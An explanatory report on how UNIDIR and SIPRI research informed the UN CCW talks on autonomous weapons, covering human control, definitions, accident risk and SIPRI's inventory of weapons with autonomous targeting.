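# UNIDIR and SIPRI research for the UN talks on autonomous weapons

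## The Geneva talks and the two institutes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or limits particular weapons, and they still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have written much of their research on the subject for delegates to these talks. Their work includes UNIDIR's papers on the concept of autonomy, SIPRI's 2017 inventory of existing weapons, and both institutes' exercises and legal studies on human control. Judging whether delegates used any of this research requires some knowledge of how the talks work and who pays for the research.

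### Basic terms

Most of the concern is about two tasks, selecting a target and attacking it, which participants in the talks call the critical functions. An aircraft that navigates or lands by itself raises few objections unless it also picks what to bomb.

Human control means the human decisions and limits that govern how a weapon uses force, including who chose the target, where and for how long the weapon may operate, and whether anyone can call it off. Campaigners and many states call a sufficient amount of it "meaningful human control", but other states dislike the phrase, and the wording has changed over the years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper in which the chair of the talks preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 delegates were arguing over "control and human judgment".

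International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take precautions. These duties fall on people and states. Much of the legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns how a commander can fulfil them when a machine makes the final choice.

### The convention and its expert group

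The CCW dates from 1981. It is a framework treaty, with a general main text and separate protocols on particular weapons. It is based on two rules of IHL, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. According to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States that want new law on autonomous weapons mostly want another protocol.

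Holding the Geneva talks under this treaty narrows them to a subset of IHL. Human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the risk of unintended escalation have come up mainly in New York, where the UN General Assembly took up the topic in 2022.

In that SIPRI study, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) trace the talks to several early warnings. A UN special rapporteur raised the issue of "lethal robotic technology" in 2010, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty in 2012, and in 2013 another special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, urged national moratoriums. Later that year, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016 they replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the talks since 2017. All CCW parties may attend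 the GGE, along with other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups.

In 2019 the GGE adopted 11 Guiding Principles. The central ones affirm that IHL applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They also affirm that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the weapons comply with the law. Others deal with legal reviews of new weapons, the danger of terrorist groups acquiring them, and risk assessment during design. The principles passed because few governments would object to any of them. The GGE adopted them without prejudging the question that divided it, which was whether the outcome should be a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law.

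The GGE, like the CCW as a whole, works by consensus, without votes. A text passes if no party objects, so one delegation can block what a hundred others want. But any text that does pass has the assent of the United States, Russia and China, which is the usual argument for keeping the subject in the CCW. The consensus rule also makes the influence of research hard to trace, because many delegations may have rewritten a phrase by the time it reaches an adopted report, and the report doesn't identify who thought of it first.

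### From the rolling text to the 2026 Review Conference

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument. The United Nations (2025) report on that year's CCW meeting reproduces the mandate. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained in a briefing that it was the first mandate to run for three years (reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The parties had hoped he would finish before the end of 2025, but he needed the full three years and 30 days of formal meetings.

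In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. By then, many states favoured a two-tiered approach, prohibiting autonomous weapons that could never comply with the law and restricting the rest.

The last session under the mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the final day, the chair proposed to stop the clock and sent delegates to another room for 7:30 p.m., according to the UN's unofficial automatic transcript. They adopted the report by consensus that night.

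Before they did, in den Bosch put on record how to read its most basic paragraph, a working characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system. A system counts if it has the relevant capability, whatever its intended use or main function. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, from a category within which the machine determines which objects to engage. The characterization covers weapons that make their own choices within a category. The CCW still has no agreed definition, and Türkiye's delegate stressed that the paragraph was descriptive and left future understandings open.

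A week later, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties review the convention every few years. He called the report "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Besides the characterization, he listed the application of IHL, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

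States had agreed on less than the word "consensus" suggests. Austria's delegate welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control. Türkiye had already declared that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the campaigners' view that the report understated the progress of three years but was good enough to start negotiations.

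The parties then disagreed over the next mandate. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported both plans and a vote on 29 October in which 163 countries backed a UN resolution on the subject. A General Assembly vote does not bind the CCW, where any of the 128 parties can still block a decision.

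The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, and delegates did not go that far. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He told Agence France-Presse that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled for "elaborate". The New Indian Express ran the agency's story as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

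The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Reuters reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. One diplomat from the pro-treaty side called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single country could block it.

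### Who the institutes are and who pays them

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that relies on voluntary contributions. The list of participants for the 2025 CCW meeting includes its representatives as observers (United Nations, 2025). SIPRI, which is outside the UN, was founded in 1966 and has its offices in Solna, next to Stockholm. It describes itself as an independent international institute that works from open sources.

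Both institutes depend on sponsors with an interest in the subject. The sponsors named in their reports on autonomous weapons include Microsoft and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, all of which are parties to the CCW. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for SIPRI's 2025 study while a Dutch ambassador was chairing the GGE, and a Swiss diplomat later presided over the Review Conference.

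SIPRI prints a notice that its Governing Board, an international panel led by the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, is not responsible for the views in its publications. UNIDIR's reports carry a similar notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors. These notices cover responsibility for a study's conclusions but not the choice of its question, and a government can influence research a good deal simply by funding one topic over another. This is a reason to look at how each study reached its results, though it is not evidence that a sponsor altered a finding.

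### How the research reaches delegates

Besides publishing reports, which is slower, the institutes make statements in meetings, give expert presentations, brief delegates and hold side events, which are talks in the same building before the formal session or over lunch. In March 2025 SIPRI held a side event on bias in autonomous weapons (SIPRI 2025). That September its researchers sat in on the GGE's debates, according to its website, and it presented its multilateral policy study in a webinar. During the GGE's last session, UNIDIR held four early-morning workshops on realistic scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons, open to any delegate who arrived in time to get a place. The two institutes have also worked together on a side event about the role of industry in military AI, which SIPRI says it organised with UNIDIR and two UN offices.

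On 3 March 2026, SIPRI and Canada's Department of National Defence jointly presented SIPRI's new report on the responsible procurement of military AI, an example of how closely this work can involve governments. Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the report, and Vincent Boulanin represented SIPRI, and Major Paul Owens represented the department. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, advertised the 50-minute event as an open briefing with a discussion. The argument was that abstract rules are put into practice during procurement. When a ministry buys a weapon, it specifies how operators will interact with the machine, lawyers review whether the weapon is lawful, and engineers test whether it does what the supplier promised.

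Canada may have done more than host. The Government of Canada's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in its register of grants, records $50,000 from the same department for a project with the same title as SIPRI's report, running from January 2025 to the end of March 2026. Given the matching title and dates, Canada, a party to the talks, probably helped pay for the research that it then presented to other parties alongside the report's author. Delegates could hear the findings and ask about them, but this doesn't show whether any of them later used the report.

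### SIPRI's study of the options for 2026

The 2025 policy study, unlike the institutes' other work, is about the talks themselves. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed state representatives from all the UN's regional groups and people from non-governmental organisations, and also drew on policy documents, statements and earlier reports. They compared possible ways forward, from carrying on as before to merging related processes or starting new ones, but did not recommend any one of them.

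Their main finding is that governments' thinking about the options is more complicated than they let on. Officials weigh how far a rule would constrain them, when to act, what their domestic politics allow and whether a process looks legitimate. They say little of this in the meetings, so the debate can seem to be only about whether to negotiate a treaty. The researchers also found some common ground, but thought it would achieve little without more political will and leadership. They also identified a missed chance to connect the subject with wider discussions of military AI.

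The claim about hidden nuance is the most interesting one and the hardest to check. The interviews were confidential, and the authors' account of their method gives neither the number of interviewees nor their names. Confidentiality probably got officials to talk, but it means readers have to take the authors' word for what they heard. The Review Conference fits the claim only in part. Diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words, and some states would not accept "negotiate", which looks a lot like the plain choice the authors called false. But states with opposite views settled on an instrument of undecided status, so there was some room between the two camps.

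Blanchard and Goussac advised states to consider all options, be open about their views, and take account of the risks that AI poses in decisions to use force more generally. They also recommended that any state seeking an instrument, whatever its form or forum, build on the GGE's rolling text.

### What counts as use

A year later that text had become the core of the GGE's final report. SIPRI's advice probably had little to do with this. The GGE had been working on the text since 2024, and SIPRI cites 39 parties and three observer states that had already called the May 2025 version a sufficient basis for fulfilling the mandate.

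The case shows why three kinds of evidence are worth separating. Documented use means that a delegation, a chair or a GGE document cites the study it draws on. Unattributed overlap means that an idea or phrase from a study appears later in the talks without a source, so influence is possible but unproven. The advice on the rolling text is a weak example, since the idea was already in circulation. Presence means only that an institute was there through its funders or events, as with the Canadian briefing.

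Overlap between studies and national statements needs careful interpretation because researchers and delegates take ideas from each other. SIPRI's researchers interview delegates and attend their debates, so a phrase that appears first in a study and then in a national statement may have come from a delegate.

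## UNIDIR's concept papers on autonomy in weapons

UNIDIR began work on autonomous weapons in 2013, the year before the CCW's first informal meeting on them. Most of its early papers came out in a series called "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies". They contain no experiments or new data. UNIDIR would typically invite a dozen or so lawyers, ethicists, computer scientists and strategists to a meeting, draw on their discussion and the literature to write a paper, and publish it in its own name. It named most of the participants but did not explain how it chose them, and some had already taken a side in the debate. The three-day meeting in March 2014 that led to the first paper included Christof Heyns, who had urged national moratoriums, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group.

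UNIDIR published two papers in 2014 on how to frame the subject and on "meaningful human control". In 2015 it published work on weapons at sea and on ethics, which it considered close to the core of the debate. It then published papers on accidents (2016), on definitions and cyber operations (2017), and on artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias (2018).

### Functions instead of whole weapons

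The first paper, UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), argues against relying on the common scale of autonomy in weapons, which runs from remote control through automation to full autonomy. States, manufacturers and experts placed the same weapon at different points on the scale. Their vocabulary mixed up objects (drones, robots), a characteristic (autonomy) and uses such as defence. A single score for a whole weapon also doesn't show which tasks the machine performs alone. UNIDIR proposed asking instead, "Autonomous in relation to what function?" SIPRI later adopted this functional approach for its inventory of existing weapons.

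Whether a weapon is acceptable depends on more than its function, so UNIDIR added other variables, adapted from a list by Kris Hammond, one of its experts. They include who sets the system's goals, how predictable it is, how often people communicate with it, how deeply it reasons, how well its sensors tell objects apart, and where it may operate. Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, works with little or no real-time human control, but it is defensive, targets objects, and operates in uncluttered surroundings. The same degree of autonomy in a city full of civilians would probably be judged differently. UNIDIR also reported a concern about drift, in which armed forces introduce a weapon in a simple setting and later use it in a complicated one without a new legal review.

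UNIDIR pointed out that some such defensive systems had served for over 30 years with little debate, and took this as evidence that people accept them. The evidence is weak, because the lack of debate may instead mean that hardly anyone outside the armed forces had thought about the question.

UNIDIR credited the phrase "critical functions" to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, and noted that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and Heyns had also singled out particular functions. A delegate who spoke of critical functions after 2014 could have taken the idea from any of them rather than from UNIDIR.

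### Meaningful human control as a frame

The second paper, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), examined the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners were then promoting to delegates. The campaign group Article 36 had coined it to refer to control over individual attacks. Other people often dropped "over individual attacks", so one speaker meant control over a weapon, another over its critical functions and another over each attack. These demands differ, since a commander can choose a weapon, test it and set its limits without controlling any particular shot.

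UNIDIR saw advantages in the phrase. Diplomats can discuss it without technical training. It focuses discussion on people's duties, which change slowly, rather than on forecasts about technology. It is consistent with IHL, which makes humans responsible for decisions, and it allows ethical concerns to be considered.

The weakness of the phrase "meaningful human control" is that every word is open to interpretation. For some people, control means that an operator watches the system and decides on each attack, which rules out autonomous weapons. Others are satisfied if engineers have designed the system to behave reliably, even if nobody is involved in the individual decision, which permits many of these weapons. UNIDIR also asked how anyone could keep control when an enemy jams communications, or when two advanced forces fight faster than people can follow.

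UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 CCW meeting. The Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, already operated without human approval of each specific target.

Limits on time and place could restore some control, and there are precedents, such as a 1907 Hague Convention that restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active. But operators might reactivate a weapon whenever its time ran out, and UNIDIR could not see how anyone would verify that a weapon out of communication range had stopped.

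The paper compared "meaningful human control" with two alternatives. The first was to ask only whether a weapon will predictably comply with IHL. Engineers can at least partly test this before deployment, but test conditions may not match the battlefield, and software needs data to stand in for legal judgement. UNIDIR asked, for example, whether an algorithm that classified all males between 15 and 45 as combatants would be acceptable. The second was to require human intent behind every lethal attack, but states would then have to decide whether a programmer's intent counts or only a commander's. UNIDIR thought meaningful human control was broad enough to include both ideas.

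UNIDIR concluded that the phrase gave states a way to discuss the problem but did not solve it. It also suggested that states might not need a precise definition, because IHL treaties never defined "unnecessary suffering" either. That is fair, but a government that intends to change nothing can also easily accept an undefined term. The GGE's 2026 report included both "control" and "human judgment", although UNIDIR had considered "judgment" the more passive term.

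UNIDIR's paper could not have made the phrase popular in the talks, because many states had already welcomed it at a meeting in May 2014. The paper came out after that meeting and cites the chair's account of it. The paper did have readers elsewhere, including the American think tank CNAS, which summarized it in *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014).

### Three approaches to definition

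UNIDIR prepared a primer, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), for the GGE's first session in November 2017. It distinguishes three types of definition. A technology-centred definition describes a physical object and its technical features, a human-centred one describes what the user still does, and a task-based, or functional, one lists the tasks that people have handed to the machine.

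C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, shows how much the choice matters. It is the land-based version of Phalanx, which protects ships from missiles. Programmers store the signatures of particular projectiles in it, and once the crew switches it on, it destroys whatever matches them.

C-RAM counts as automatic under a technology-centred definition that separates automatic from autonomous machines, because it follows fixed rules. Adding learning software might make it count as autonomous without changing what it does to its targets. Delegates could instead try to exempt defensive weapons, but UNIDIR pointed out that a defensive and an offensive system can be physically identical and differ only in the conditions under which they may fire.

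The human-centred answer depends on how the crew operates the system, so two units with the same equipment could be classified differently. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that C-RAM's operation was disputed. It was widely reported to run in automatic mode, but others claimed that a human was in the loop for every engagement.

Under the task-based approach, C-RAM counts as autonomous because it detects, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. This classification depends on what "select" means. C-RAM does select targets if the word means choosing among objects at the moment of attack. But if it means deciding which signatures to store, people did that in advance, and hardly any weapon would select a target.

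UNIDIR also reviewed six working definitions. The last column below applies each wording to C-RAM, which UNIDIR did not do.

| Definition | What makes a weapon count | C-RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It selects and attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Out, if the crew can still stop it |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | Out |
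| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | In |
| Switzerland | It partly or fully replaces a human in tasks that IHL governs | In |
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can decide its own course of action | Out |
| United States | Once active, it can select and attack targets without further human input, even under supervision | In |

The Swiss wording might cover almost every modern weapon, while the Dutch wording might cover little more than swarms and submersibles without communications. The Dutch government saw no reason why a state would want a weapon outside human control.

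UNIDIR thought the definitions varied because each covers some concerns and omits others. C-RAM targets projectiles, so people who fear that machines will misidentify civilians have little reason to worry about it, but it may greatly worry those who fear that machines reacting to each other will escalate a crisis. UNIDIR also suspected that some governments avoided a broad definition because it might cast doubt on weapons they already owned.

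It therefore recommended describing the whole category first, then identifying the troubling uses, and only then discussing rules. It also suggested that the three approaches could work in sequence, with states agreeing first on the role they wanted for humans, then on the tasks that threatened that role, and finally on technical features. This sequence is logical, but it starts with the question governments have found hardest to agree on.

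The task-based approach also leaves gaps. Software at a headquarters may help choose targets without being part of any weapon. Several machines may together select and attack targets even if none of them can do both alone.

UNIDIR found another loophole in the American policy, under which a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the specific target group. A commander could name a class as broad as "vehicles" and leave the real choice to the machine. The GGE chair's statement of September 2026 addresses much the same gap, since weapons that choose within a category fall under the GGE's characterization. The overlap is unattributed and does not establish that UNIDIR influenced the chair, because both could have started from the American directive, which had contrasted specific groups with autonomous selection since 2012.

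### Accidents and the limits of supervision

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) challenges an assumption behind much of the argument about control, that a human supervisor makes a weapon safer. UNIDIR used "accident" to mean a failure that harms people nobody intended to harm, or that causes harm at a time or place nobody intended.

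The reasoning comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied disasters in complex and tightly coupled systems. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so a fault in one part immediately affects the next. Together, these properties allow a trivial error to spread before anyone understands it. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings contradicted their idea of how the plant worked. UNIDIR expected many autonomous weapons to have both properties, and thought machine learning would make the hidden interactions harder to find.

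Adding safeguards does not necessarily make a system safer. A backup is one more component that can fail or interact with the others, and people may take greater risks because they have it. Automation usually changes the human's job to watching and interpreting, which may be harder, rather than eliminating it. Aircraft autopilots have contributed to accidents while working correctly, because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what the system was doing.

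UNIDIR doubted that human-machine teams would be enough, because the machine acts by itself, gives weak feedback, and does things its operator did not expect. The operator then has to step in quickly, when they least understand what is happening. People also trust automated advice too readily and think they understand machines better than they do. UNIDIR feared that designers and operators would become scapegoats for weapons they could not reasonably control.

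The paper also describes a more optimistic school of thought. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest, which researchers attribute to good organisation and constant training. UNIDIR thought an army would struggle to run autonomous weapons in the same way, because enemies interfere on purpose and a commander may value radio silence above the ability to monitor a weapon. But UNIDIR also recalled that the world had come close to using nuclear weapons more than once and that the intuition of individual people had prevented it. That example favours human supervision, so the evidence supports the claim that supervision is insufficient but not the claim that it is useless.

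UNIDIR did not say how often accidents would happen. *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016), the slides for a UNIDIR event that April, defines risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, but estimates neither. Its cases come from reactors, spacecraft and aviation, and it does not compare accidents involving autonomous weapons with the mistakes soldiers make using ordinary ones.

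### Failures that are certain but unspecified

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), one of two longer studies that developed the argument, deals with predictability and understandability, which most participants in the debate consider vital for military AI. According to the summary in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), both qualities depend on the surroundings and the people involved, so engineers cannot measure them just once. A weapon that its designer finds predictable on a test range may still surprise a commander in a city.

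In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) focused on data. In war, a weapon may collect data that is incomplete, inaccurate or false, or that differs from the data its developers used. No test can cover every combination of data fault and setting. An army can therefore be sure that the weapon will sometimes fail, but not know how or when.

This makes it harder to decide who is responsible. If a legal review finds no specific reason to expect a certain data fault, the commander has no duty to guard against it, and it is hard to blame anyone for ignoring it if it kills civilians. Yet the commander knew that all such systems fail, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. If responsibility requires specific knowledge, nobody may be responsible, but if general knowledge is enough, anyone who deploys the weapon may be responsible for failures that no one could have described beforehand.

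The dilemma is less severe if the duty applies to the decision to use the weapon in a particular place. Commanders can often foresee whether civilians will be nearby when something goes wrong, even if they cannot foresee the fault itself. This does not settle how much unexplained risk the law should allow.

In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel described the failures of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" and said this made the systems unique among complex weapons. "Unique" is probably too strong, because UNIDIR's 2016 paper had found unforeseen failures in reactors and space shuttles. The difference seems to be one of degree.

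Some of the technical claims in these papers are now dated. In 2016 UNIDIR wrote that nobody could formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave. Researchers have since proved limited properties of small neural networks, though not the full behaviour of large ones in open environments. In 2017 UNIDIR expected machines to have trouble recognising human intent for some time, so it doubted that anyone could build a weapon that met the British definition. Language models now follow loosely worded instructions and infer much of what a user wants, so such a weapon looks far less remote. The statement by Spazian and colleagues that AI could perform only narrow tasks under specific conditions is also out of date.

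The argument about accidents still applies to better AI, however. Large models remain hard to interpret, and a capable system with more freedom to act can surprise its operators in more ways. Synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real datasets, can partly make up for the shortage of realistic training data. UNIDIR's 2023 primer on synthetic data says it shortens training but warns of significant risks.

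### Summaries for delegates, and evidence of use

By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 studies, more than most delegates were likely to read. Spazian and colleagues condensed them into a short guide on six GGE topics: definitions, weapon characteristics, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews. Each chapter summarises the GGE's discussion and then lists UNIDIR's findings, with footnotes to the GGE documents and UNIDIR studies. The match between the two is weak evidence of UNIDIR's influence on the GGE, because Spazian and colleagues selected findings to fit the GGE's agenda.

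*Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares the proposals that states submitted up to the end of 2022. It sorts their wording into tables on 11 themes, from IHL to the possible benefits of autonomy, to identify where they agree and differ. The proposals ranged from a binding instrument, which Chile and Mexico wanted, to the non-binding principles and good practices proposed by the United States and five partners.

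This is probably the most practical of UNIDIR's papers for a negotiator, though it acknowledges limits. The proposals differ in purpose and length, and states understand even "emerging technologies" differently, so shared wording may hide disagreement. UNIDIR first drafted the paper as a supporting document for its own roundtable in May 2022.

UNIDIR presented its ideas to delegates at two online side events in 2021, one on *Known Unknowns* in August and one on predictability and understandability in September, both while the GGE was in session. The events do not show that delegates used those ideas.

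The Netherlands is a more suggestive case. It helped to fund the 2014 papers, and a Dutch diplomat gave the closing remarks at UNIDIR's event on human control that October. In 2017 the Dutch government submitted a working paper that endorsed "meaningful human control in the wider loop", which includes planning before the attack. But the phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, and UNIDIR's primer criticised the "wider loop" as unclear.

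Other overlaps between UNIDIR's work and the GGE's are no stronger as evidence of influence. UNIDIR held an expert meeting on autonomy and cyber operations in 2015, and the GGE chair asked in a discussion paper of September 2017 whether autonomous weapons would be susceptible to hacking. UNIDIR published its primer on algorithmic bias in 2018, and the GGE mentioned biases in training data in its 2019 report. UNIDIR's work came first in both cases and could have influenced the GGE, but hacking and biased data were obvious concerns that many other people were raising.

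UNODA lists ten working papers and about 20 written contributions for the 2021 sessions alone. A footnote to UNIDIR in any of them would count as documented use by the delegation concerned. Spazian and colleagues had every reason to mention such a citation but reported none. Delegations may still have used UNIDIR's concept papers, but this is unproven.

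## SIPRI's inventory of autonomy in existing weapons

SIPRI counted existing military systems that had some autonomy, while UNIDIR examined the concept itself. SIPRI started the project in February 2016, when delegates still disagreed about whether any existing weapon could be called "autonomous". Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a primer on the technology, promised them a "reality check". SIPRI planned four working papers and a final report in early 2017. Its publication list has only two of the papers, both from December 2016. SIPRI launched the final report in November 2017, in the week of the GGE's first session. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work.

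### What the dataset counts

For *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the final report of the SIPRI project of the same name, Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year reading and interviewing experts, and compiled a dataset of 381 military systems. They concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. Their sources included trade guides, company websites, press releases, news reports, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They aimed for at least three independent sources on each system, but had trouble verifying many of the entries, and colour-coded them by reliability.

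SIPRI had borrowed UNIDIR's functional approach, so a system qualified for the dataset if it did something by itself in any of five areas: moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, cooperating with other systems or troops, and managing its own condition, for example by recharging. The total therefore counts both a surveillance drone that lands itself and a gun that fires by itself. Of the 381 systems, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of 11 was unclear. Developers had finished only 225 of the 381.

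The more relevant systems are the 154 that used autonomy for at least some steps of targeting. In 50 of these, the software was a decision aid, which could find, track and rank targets but left the decision to fire to a person. Another 31 were decision aids, but SIPRI could not tell whether they could also fire by themselves. A further 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, and this figure is the study's closest equivalent to a count of autonomous weapons. The remaining 24 were not known to be armed and passed information about targets to people or other weapons.

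In a footnote to the figure of 49, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that they could not determine whether the recognition software was linked to automatic fire control. That makes little sense for weapons they had just listed as able to attack on their own, so the footnote probably belongs to the group of 31.

### How the weapons recognise targets

Most of these weapons find targets with automatic target recognition (ATR), software invented in the 1970s. It compares sensor data with stored signatures and reports whether they match. It typically recognises a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. It cannot learn a new signature once the weapon is in use.

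Boulanin and Verbruggen considered automatic target recognition (ATR) rudimentary. It worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose sharply in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Only robotic sentry guns used it to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian. ATR meets the duty of distinction only crudely, by ignoring anything that doesn't match a known target. It cannot assess whether civilians are next to the target, which is necessary for judging whether the harm would be proportionate.

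SIPRI gave two reasons for the slow progress. The first was that developers need examples of each target in many settings and weather conditions, and armed forces often classify such data. The second was that although machine learning could reduce the programming work, nobody could be sure how a trained system would react to something unlike its training data.

### Phalanx, and what supervision adds

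The Phalanx gun, whose land-based version is the C-RAM system that UNIDIR discussed, is the last line of defence for a ship under missile attack. Its radar picks up an object and its computer checks three things:

1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Will it hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path?
3. How fast is it moving?

Phalanx fires only at objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between a preset minimum and maximum, which the crew can adjust. If several objects qualify, guns of this kind generally fire at the most imminent threat first. A commander decides when to switch the system on, and an operator watches it and can stop it.

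None of the three checks identifies the object. An aircraft flying away fails the first, and an airliner passing well to one side fails the second, but a friendly jet flying straight at the ship would pass all three at certain speeds. Air-defence crews reduce this risk by loading the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking out zones where it is safe to fire. Larger missile-defence systems often send a radio challenge too, though close-in guns rarely can, and the challenge can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. People therefore exercise most of their control over a Phalanx before any target appears.

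Armed forces accept this because people react too slowly. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, and nobody inside the tank could approve each shot in that time.

Automatic air defence is also common. SIPRI found it in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. But the accompanying map includes "semi-automatic" systems, so some of the 89 countries may not let such weapons fire without approval.

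Boulanin and Verbruggen used the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 to show the limits of human supervision, the usual reassurance about autonomy in weapons. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down the commercial airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had reportedly identified the aircraft's signal as civilian and correctly shown that it was climbing. The crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, believed a combat aircraft was descending towards them and decided to fire.

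In this case Aegis supplied accurate data and people still made the wrong decision, so having a human present does not guarantee a sound one. Boulanin and Verbruggen attributed such failures to poor training and to displays too complicated for an emergency, a concern they shared with UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents. The case does not show that the computer should have decided, because knowing whether an object is climbing does not settle whether a ship may lawfully destroy it.

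### Loitering weapons

Most of the weapons that could attack on their own were defensive. They protected a ship, base or vehicle against incoming threats, with a crew close by. Loitering weapons, by contrast, fly to an area, circle until they find a target, and dive into it, so nobody needs to locate the specific target before launch.

SIPRI found only four loitering weapons in service that could do all this without a person: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. The Harpy, the oldest, hunts radar installations. People set the area, the type of target and the time limit in advance, but the limit can be long, since the Harpy NG can stay up for nine hours. The three newer models also have a mode in which an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Armed forces seemed to prefer that mode for targets such as armoured vehicles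 and to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator involved when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. The weapon hit six targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had all started developing similar weapons but cancelled them, partly because of cost, technical problems and unease about autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

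Boulanin and Verbruggen called loitering weapons the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously. This holds only within their dataset, which left out guided munitions because mapping them "would have been a study in itself". Their chapter on guided munitions describes an exception, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, then in service, and compares it to a loitering weapon. Operators could give the missile an area and a type of target instead of a specific target, and it would search for a match by itself.

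### What the inventory cannot show

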